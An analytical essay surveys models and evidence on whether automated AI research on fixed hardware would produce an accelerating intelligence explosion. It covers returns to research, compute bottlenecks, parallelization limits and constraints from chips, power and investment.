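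This is inconsistent, because the team had an intelligence of 1 and built an AI of 2. In a follow-up post, Naam corrects this by assuming that an intelligence of 1 can create an intelligence of 2. The next AI then reaches 2.83, and its successors reach 3.36, 3.67 and so on. Every AI is more intelligent than its maker, but the series levels off towards a limit of 4.

The limit of 4 also assumes that each AI gets the same amount of time and has to start the design from scratch. Real researchers build on earlier work. Suppose that reaching an intelligence of N takes N² units of work in total, and each AI inherits the work already done. Going from 1 to 2 takes three more units, from 2 to 3 takes five, and from 3 to 4 takes seven. The AI's speed rises at the same rate, so each step takes equally long. Intelligence then grows linearly without limit, though its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

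In Jones's terms, Naam's square law is a loop with an r of 0.5. If difficulty rose in direct proportion to intelligence, r would be 1 and growth would be exponential. Naam is right that a steeper rise would prevent a runaway as long as the hardware stays fixed. But he took the square from chemistry by analogy, and we have no particular reason to think designing minds follows the same rule.

Gwern objects more generally to using complexity theory. Its results usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases of a problem, but a useful answer seldom needs to be exact. A standard example of a problem that quickly becomes intractable is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also computationally hard,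 but machines play both far better than people.

Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so two systems with the same theoretical limit may differ a thousandfold in speed. Small advantages on individual tasks can add up to a large overall advantage in the world. An AI could also acquire more computers, though Naam assumes it can't.

These replies count against the claim that complexity theory limits how useful an advantage over humans could be, but they are weaker evidence that self-improvement would accelerate. An approximate design for a better mind may be good enough, but finding each further improvement could still take more and more work. The reply about acquiring computers doesn't apply to a loop that has to sustain itself on fixed hardware, so we need measurements of r for that case.

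### Estimates of r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted versions of Jones's equation to six records of progress in *Estimating Idea Production*.

| Field and period | What improved | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Compute needed for training | 1.4 | 90% range 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Experience needed to learn a task | 1.6 | 90% range 0.5 to 3.7 |
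| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Speed at checking whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 | 90% range 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Speed at finding the best plan within given limits | 1.1 | 90% range 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Stockfish chess program, 2013–2024 | Compute needed for a given strength | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 |
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Output from given labour and capital | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if more research helps at all |

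The first four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes a fizzle. That estimate is based on little evidence. The team took another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and combined it with the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

For each of these four fields, the team had only one average rate of improvement, and measured research effort by counting the people who had published on the subject. One data point can't determine three unknowns, so the results depend partly on the team's starting assumption, which had a median r of exactly 1 and a 90 percent range from about 0.03 to 37. The data narrowed this range considerably, but the team couldn't use them to test whether Jones's equation was the right one.

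The chess record is much richer, with 255 measurements of the strength of the program, Stockfish, and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. The full model gives an r of 0.8. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives 2.4, which is far too high because that method works only once efficiency and testing have settled into a steady relationship, and they had not. With an r of 0.8, tests growing at 23 percent a year would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent, so most of the observed pace was temporary.

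The rough figure of 5 for chips comes from the same kind of division. An error as large as the one for chess would still leave it above 1, but might not leave the figure for computer vision above 1, since the simple method gives 1.45 there.

The estimate for the American economy has a different weakness. The number of researchers and the economy's productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for separating λ from β. Erdil and his co-authors could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect, and they conclude that the data of Bloom and colleagues give only weak evidence that research effort, as measured, drove productivity at all. This weakens the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it hardly helps the optimists, because their argument depends on research effort having an effect.

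### Adjusting the estimates for AI

Eth and Davidson start from these figures and give most weight to computer vision because it is closest to modern AI. They report that a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI found an r at least as high for large language models. For algorithms in general, they estimate an r of about 4 by dividing a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. They advise taking this estimate "with an especially large grain of salt".

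They then adjust r upward twice. Training efficiency leaves out gains from better prompting, from the software around a model and from running it faster, and these gains multiply together. Counting them might raise r by up to a factor of two. Training efficiency also leaves out wholly new abilities, which might double r again. Their best guess for recent AI research is an r of about 1 to 4.

Eth and Davidson's last adjustment lowers their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 by assuming that hardware stays fixed. All the historical gains came while computing power was growing rapidly, and researchers may have needed that growth to find better algorithms. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely", but that nobody can be confident either way.

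Their caution is justified, because the range sits evenly on both sides of the threshold. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, and research output is proportional to the number of automated researchers. With an r of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so efficiency rises eightfold in seven months and takes another eight months to double again. With an r of 2, each doubling is faster than the last, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in under three and a half months. The adjustments that produced the range are also judgments rather than measurements. If one of the two upward adjustments were unnecessary, most of the range would lie below 1.

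Progress could still be fast for a while before a fizzle. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings together give about a thirtyfold improvement in under a year. They think that would roughly match the current pace of AI progress from all sources, including new hardware.

### How far an acceleration could go

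Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there indefinitely. There is a limit to how capable the AI running on a fixed set of chips can be, and at that limit further research would bring no gains, so r would be zero. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit lies just above human level. They expect that training the first systems able to automate AI research will take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

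Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the size of the acceleration in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their model lets r fall as software approaches its limits, and it samples from wide ranges for the starting value of r, the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in that time.

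If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, three years of progress would multiply it by a thousand and ten years by ten billion. In this model, all of that gain would have to come from better software. The model's probabilities depend on ranges that are again largely guesses. Still, the claim that r is above 1 is separate from the claim that growth continues for many orders of magnitude, and Thorstad mainly disputes the second.

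### From human researchers to automated ones

All these estimates come from human research, and r could be quite different for an automated workforce.

The estimate of r depends on whose research effort we count. The efficiency of computer vision doubled every nine months, and the simple estimate of r, 1.45, implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. But most authors probably had little to do with improving the best systems. If the effort that mattered had doubled every eight months, r would be about 0.9, which would imply that growth stalls. A small group of leading laboratories can easily grow faster than a whole field because it starts from a lower base.

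Counting researchers can also bias the estimate of r downward. When a field expands quickly, the newcomers may be less able or less experienced than the people already there, so effective effort grows more slowly than the number of researchers. Copies of an AI system would not have this problem, since they would all be equally capable.

People in one field also benefit from work in others. Computer vision researchers used chips, programming tools and mathematics developed elsewhere, and a count of their own papers leaves out that work. A self-improvement loop that ran much faster than the rest of science would have to do without most of this outside work or reproduce it.

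Growing hardware may also have hidden some of the diminishing returns. Each generation of larger computers let researchers try methods that had been impractical, so they could make the easiest discoveries at each new scale. Eth and Davidson note that an automated workforce on fixed hardware would soon run out of easy discoveries at its own scale, and its returns might then fall more steeply than researchers' returns have in the past.

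The amount of duplicated effort might also change. In the chess data, λ was about 0.39 and β about 0.48. If automated researchers shared their results so well that λ rose to 0.6, r would rise from 0.8 to about 1.3 without ideas becoming easier to find. If thousands of near-identical copies kept having the same ideas, λ would fall and r would drop further below 1. Nobody has measured λ for a large automated workforce.

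The value of r when automation begins may differ from its value in the years before. Cancer research became more productive for about a decade before it became less so, and automation could make it practical to do research that was never worth a person's time, such as checking every failed experiment for missed clues. Eth and Davidson also argue that r is more likely to still be above 1 if AI systems take over the research sooner, because people will have found fewer of the available improvements by then.

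## Limits inside the research process: experiments, time and coordination

The rule that growth accelerates when r is above 1 comes from an equation in which labour is the only input to research. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company could run as many automated researchers as it liked but never got more chips for experiments, its progress would depend on how far extra thinking could make up for the missing experiments.

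### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Butter and margarine are substitutes, while left and right shoes are complements. Economists often describe the cases in between with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on the two inputs, research output F is

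F = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, and both start at 1. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose L rises a thousandfold while E stays at 1. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½. The average of 1 and the square root of 1,000 is 16.3, and squaring that gives an output of 266. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. The average of 1 and one thousandth is slightly more than a half, and inverting that gives an output just under 2, which adding more researchers can never push past 2.

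| Elasticity of substitution σ | Output with 1,000 times the researchers | With a million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) substitute this formula for the labour term in Jones's equation and hold compute fixed. If σ is above 1, lasting acceleration still requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r must exceed 2. Eth and Davidson assumed these values of σ and the weights when they halved their estimate of r to allow for fixed hardware. If σ is below 1, acceleration can last only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers could produce an explosion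 without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

These conditions apply to the long run, and a loop may behave differently at first. If σ is 2 and r is 1.2, growth slows until the automated workforce is 25 times its starting size, then accelerates. If σ is 0.83 and r is 3, growth accelerates until the workforce is 32 times its starting size, then slows. So even if experiments and researchers are complements, growth could accelerate considerably before the shortage of compute slows it.

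### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs. Companies behave this way when compute can replace labour, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

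They then repeated the analysis on the assumption that research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. As the largest models grow, each of these experiments takes more compute. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and wages fell as a share of costs, as expected if people can't replace experiments. The estimate of σ was now −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not increase research output.

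The same records therefore support either a runaway loop or one that barely starts. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They have better data for raw compute, but adding the size of the training runs to the analysis changed the estimate enormously, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The data on research compute are especially weak. A news report put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs,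 which would mean experiments used nine times as much compute as training, not a third as much. An error that large wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, their estimate for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below the threshold of 1, though close enough that the difference could be chance. They call for caution because they have few observations and can't tell which version is correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

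### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

With so little evidence from AI itself, sceptics have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit any speed-up to five or six times, however many researchers a company had. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives many reasons not to apply such figures to AI research.

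The estimates of σ come from factories where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Under the formula above, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, a difference that is hard to detect in messy data. With a thousand times as many researchers, the multipliers are 2 and 266. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, probably because managers eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

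Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas a self-improving system could supply smarter and faster ones. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. Better researchers could design more informative experiments, stop the hopeless ones early, and learn more from small tests. Davidson says that "optimising every part of the stack" would do much less for a washing-machine factory.

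His most important point is that researchers can run more experiments even if they get no more chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and better algorithms don't make those more plentiful. The company uses the same algorithms to make its largest model more capable, so near-frontier experiments must use more capable models too.

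Davidson answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against the most extreme version of the bottleneck claim, but a weaker one against milder versions, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and some of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage increases with scale.

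A reader of Davidson's essay raised a more basic problem with the formula. The formula treats compute and labour symmetrically, so it also limits how much compute can help. Suppose today's AI companies had their present staff but only one person with an abacus to do all their calculations. With a low σ, the formula would imply that modern chips could make their research only a few times faster, which is absurd. The result depends on which input is scarce at the start, and nobody has shown that compute and labour are in balance now. The reader estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and research labour by three or four, so extra researchers might be worth more than the formula suggests.

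Davidson guesses that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He says that values in this range make little difference until research labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This seems to understate the difference, since the outputs for 0.83 and 1 in the table above already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown a thousandfold. He is far from certain, and gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone will raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

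All of these replies depend on small experiments being a good guide to large models. Josephson (2025) disputes this in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, which describes research by his team at the University of Chicago. The team found that, roughly, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

For example, suppose a company is choosing between two new training methods. The first saves 10 percent of the compute at every scale. The second uses 5 percent more in small tests but saves half the compute in the largest training runs. If the company can afford only small tests, it will adopt the first and discard the better one. More researchers could help if they predicted the second method's advantage from theory or from a trend across small tests of several sizes. But such predictions need occasional checks at large scale, which the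 company can't afford.

### Better algorithms that wait for bigger training runs

Suppose the company finds good methods anyway. It may still lack the compute to benefit from them. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model. The usual assumption is that capability C is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T, as in the definition of effective compute. They replace it with

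C = min(A, T)·T

where min(A, T) means whichever of A and T is smaller.

If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000, and doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because T is now the smaller number. Under the usual assumption, capability would have reached 100,000. Automated researchers could keep improving their algorithms for years without making the company's models any better.

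But if the company later doubled its training compute to 200, capability would rise fourfold to 40,000, because the new chips would also make some of the unused improvements useful. A loop that seemed to have stalled on fixed hardware could therefore produce a sudden jump in capability when new chips arrived. In this model, extra compute alone can also raise measured efficiency, as with the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM.

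Nobody thinks the real relationship is this stark, but Cunningham and colleagues use it to show what could follow if algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs, as the comparison of transformers with older networks suggests. They also offer a counterargument, that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their companies kept buying more chips. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than anybody had, and they couldn't have tested them. A system told to improve itself on fixed hardware would have different incentives and might find ways to get more out of small training runs, as some university laboratories do today. Economists call such a shift directed technical change.

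The reply is plausible, but it holds only if enough good small-scale methods exist. University researchers have for years had a strong incentive to find such methods. Their record is only a rough guide to what an automated workforce could find, because that workforce would be much larger.

### How far research can be divided

Compute is not the only thing that could hold back a large automated workforce. Some work has to happen in sequence. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies a rule from computer design, Amdahl's law, to scientific research. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

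1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If 40 percent of the work becomes 90 times faster, all of it together gets done only about 65 percent faster. Duraisamy acknowledges that this calculation is simplistic, partly because the share of work that speeds up can change. A laboratory that had to wait for slow experiments would try to rely on them less.

The economist Phil Trammell thinks standard models of self-improvement overlook the limits on doing research in parallel. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery add no more knowledge than one. More researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results.

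Jones's equation allows for duplicated effort but doesn't limit the speed of progress, so it implies that a large enough staff could make any amount of progress in any length of time. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

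He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. Examples are a simulator that can test many factory layouts simultaneously and the software Anthropic has built to coordinate teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the technology for using them together.

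Trammell distinguishes three cases for a loop that would otherwise accelerate without limit. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the acceleration is unaffected. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but less quickly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

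A simple version shows how much difference this could make. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5, and the largest number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises by m percent for each 1 percent rise in A. If m is at least 1, the growth exponent p is 1.2, and A rises a thousandfold in 5.4 years from a starting pace of one doubling a year. If m is 0.8, p falls to 1.08 and the same rise takes 7.7 years. If m is two-thirds, p is 1 and it takes ten years. If m is lower still, growth slows over time, even though r is still 1.5. If Trammell is right, a reliable estimate of r would not be enough to predict an explosion, but an r below 1 would still be evidence against one on fixed inputs.

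He gives two reasons why AI research can't be divided without limit. The first is that experiments have what he calls serial depth. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips can run more experiments side by side but can't finish each one arbitrarily fast. If an experiment takes a week and its result determines what to try next, a line of research gets 52 attempts a year no matter how many researchers work on it. A company can't avoid this sequence by trying everything at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion adjustable parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, and storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Serial depth is also one source of the minimum generation time that Ord thinks would prevent singular growth.

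Trammell's other reason is coordination. A million researchers have to choose different projects, learn from one another's results and combine their work. AI systems should be better at this than people. New copies can start with all the knowledge of the existing ones, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Presumably they won't leave to found rival companies. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time rise in how many researchers can work together, but that doesn't remove the ceiling.

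Copies of today's models also tend to share the same biases, as a thousand copies of Priestley would. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, but he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Greater variety would not reduce the number of research steps that must be done in sequence.

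Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He objects to the usual evidence for one, and especially to forecasts of when it will happen. He also notes that AI systems could become better researchers individually, which might let them reach the same result in fewer rounds of experiment. A limit on numbers would then matter less.

### Losses inside the laboratory

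Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, draws a more sceptical conclusion from his experience training language models. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that a runaway loop is possible only if AI systems can keep improving their successors, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. He accepts that models already help improve models, but he expects the loop to lose so much efficiency that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

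Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow, because agents do well mainly where there is a single score to improve, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything worse. He says that in the later stages of training, more than 90 percent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He remembers similar excitement about software that searched automatically for better network designs when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but the software never changed how he worked.

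His other main worry is finding enough useful work for large numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks for them every day. He expects AI systems to have the same problem when they direct other agents, because similar models propose similar solutions. He also thinks people will continue to decide which projects get scarce chips, but considers this a fairly minor source of delay.

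This is informed testimony about how laboratories work, but it doesn't measure the losses. The limit on how many tasks a person can invent might also be a poor guide to a system that can consider the results of thousands of experiments at once. Lambert's point about similar models is stronger, and Trammell agrees that it describes today's systems.

In the growth model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth slows if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, even if AI gets rapidly better at the tasks it can do, because people become the limiting input. Growth also slows if AI systems become more capable without becoming cheaper to run. The company then has a fixed population of automated researchers, which can't sustain exponential growth in a model where ideas get harder to find.

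Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. But the simulation also lets higher output pay for more research, so the result doesn't apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips. They and the sceptics disagree largely about how quickly AI will take over the remaining human tasks, which none of these models can determine.

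### Whether gains survive a trip round the loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines losses and delays in one model. Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev asks how much further improvement each improvement in AI goes on to cause, and calls the answer the recursive reproduction number:

reproduction number = χa / h

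Here a is the boost that a small gain in capability would give to later research if nothing were lost, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment, and h is how much harder the gain makes further progress. (Burtsev writes σ for h, but this σ is unrelated to substitution.) Gains amplify from one development cycle to the next if the expression is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

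Suppose a small gain would make research 3 percent more productive if nothing were lost, but also makes further progress 2 percent harder. If half the boost survives, the reproduction number is 0.75 and the gain fades, whereas if four-fifths survives, the number is 1.2 and the gain grows. Lambert's losses could therefore decide the outcome even if AI systems were excellent researchers. A laboratory could reduce these losses without replacing its human staff, for example by checking and adopting agents' suggestions more quickly.

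The model also includes a delay, which is roughly Ord's generation time. The delay limits how fast gains can amplify but doesn't affect whether they do. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much compute or staff the company adds. In Burtsev's basic model, extra compute speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, because it brings the next improvement and the next difficulty closer by the same amount. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop is amplifying itself, and a loop that has just started to amplify may not progress unusually fast.

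Burtsev also assumes that each research paradigm has a frontier and that progress gets harder as AI approaches it. Under these assumptions, any period of amplification ends unless a breakthrough moves the frontier. In his illustrative scenarios, AGI (broadly competent AI) is halfway to the frontier and ASI (far more capable AI) is four-fifths of the way there.

| Boost a | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI | Whether gains ever amplify |
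|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 72 | no |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 | no |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | slightly, for a while |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 | yes |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 | yes |

These are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and had no direct estimates of a, χ or h. In the second row, the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself and gains always fade, but ASI still arrives about 22 years earlier than it would with no feedback.

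Ideas can also move between companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and the ideas each passes on add 0.4 to the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but the pair has a combined reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements from inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

### Experiments that could measure the limits

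Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. The most direct experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but admit it would be expensive. A cheaper version could use AI agents instead of human researchers.

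With even less effort, companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help set the weights on the two inputs, which are also unknown. But as the factory example shows, the effect of a doubling barely depends on σ, so companies would also need to ask about much larger changes, where managers' guesses would be less reliable.

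Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. One candidate problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train faster. Researchers could see at what size a group begins to duplicate its own work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. If the time varied, the diminishing returns to a larger group would be hard to separate from the growing difficulty of the problem. The contest's history might also help, because improvements that work independently could have been found in any order or all at once, while those that build on one another probably had to come in sequence.

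METR published a related result for NanoGPT in July 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, METR interviewed contributors and estimated that each 1 percent increase in training speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then gain very little from searching further.

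This is some of the most direct evidence for a limit inside the research process, and it favours the sceptics. But the curve for agents comes from a single run, and the human cost comes from interviews. The agents' budget paid for both thinking and experiments, so the result doesn't show which of them ran short. METR also did not vary the number of agents, as Trammell suggests doing. NanoGPT is far too small to reveal methods that work only at scale. Testing for those would take much larger models and therefore much more compute, which may itself be scarce.

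## Limits outside the laboratory: chips, power, data and money

A company whose research stalls for lack of compute can try to buy more chips, and AI companies have been buying them on a huge scale. Sceptics expect chips, electricity, data or money to run short, while optimists expect AI to become valuable enough to bring in more money and pay for more of the other three.

### The growth of compute

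Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Sales have recently grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold.

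The total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it, so if the additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will fall towards that rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Raw computing power may understate what these chips can do for a self-improvement loop. Running automated researchers also takes a lot of memory and fast connections between chips. Taking these into account, Epoch AI found that the capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

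The leading laboratories have grown faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic could outpace the industry because they started with a small share of the world's computing power, and even at the end of 2025 they probably used only 15 to 20 percent. If their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20 percent share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

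Some of this growth requires no new chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its rival xAI had built. But once the leading AI companies use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as manufacturers can expand the supply.

### How long spending can keep rising

Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The largest cloud companies, which do much of this spending, have been raising theirs by about 70 percent a year. Suppose AI spending starts at $1 trillion, and world output starts at $120 trillion and grows by 5 percent a year in dollars.

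| Yearly growth in AI spending | Time to pass 1% of world output | Time to pass 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 14 months | 16 years |
| 70% | 5 months | 5 years |
| 100% | 3 months | 4 years |

At the current growth rate of 70 percent, AI spending would reach a tenth of world output by about 2031. Investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, is roughly a quarter of world output, so AI would account for about two-fifths of all investment. The growth rate in the bottom row is slightly below what Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories would need to keep quadrupling their compute once they could no longer gain market share. Epoch AI considers that pace feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

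The companies' own cash would fall short much sooner. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Spending was growing at about 70 percent a year and cash flow at about 23 percent, so spending would exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026, as The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* reported. If both trends continued for two more years, spending would be 1.9 times cash flow, and the companies would have to cover nearly half of it with savings or outside funding.

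Alphabet has already raised outside money by selling $85 billion of new shares, and Amazon has done so by issuing bonds. The financial data company FactSet (2026) expects outside financing to be prominent for the next few years, and thinks long-run spending will depend on how quickly AI revenue catches up. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in its *AI data centers*, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both could easily be right, since investors will cover a gap between spending and revenue for some years if they expect it to close.

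Even if spending stopped rising, compute would keep growing. Suppose the world's stock of compute has been tripling every year, annual spending then stays flat, and each dollar buys 30 percent more compute every year. If no chips wear out, the stock still grows by a factor of 1.9 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third, and the factor gradually falls towards 1.3. A shortage of money would therefore look like a long slowdown, probably with no obvious moment at which progress stopped.

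### Power and memory

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. This implies that developers get about 1.4 times as much computation from each watt every year. If the supply of power stopped growing, they could still add computation at roughly this rate by replacing old chips, as long as chip designers kept improving efficiency.

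*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extended earlier trends to estimate that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. OpenAI's data centres had a combined 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, which makes it easier to find enough power but harder to coordinate the run. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it, so some developers have installed their own gas turbines.

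By May 2026, memory accounted for nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Halving the cost of every other component would therefore reduce the total component cost by only about a sixth. Only a few companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and they can't expand production quickly.

Shortages were already raising prices in 2026. Epoch AI found that demand for AI models' output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, although computation normally gets cheaper. This affects research as well as customers, because a laboratory has to divide its chips between paying users and its own experiments. The more users will pay, the more revenue the laboratory gives up to run each experiment.

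### What slower compute growth would do to capabilities

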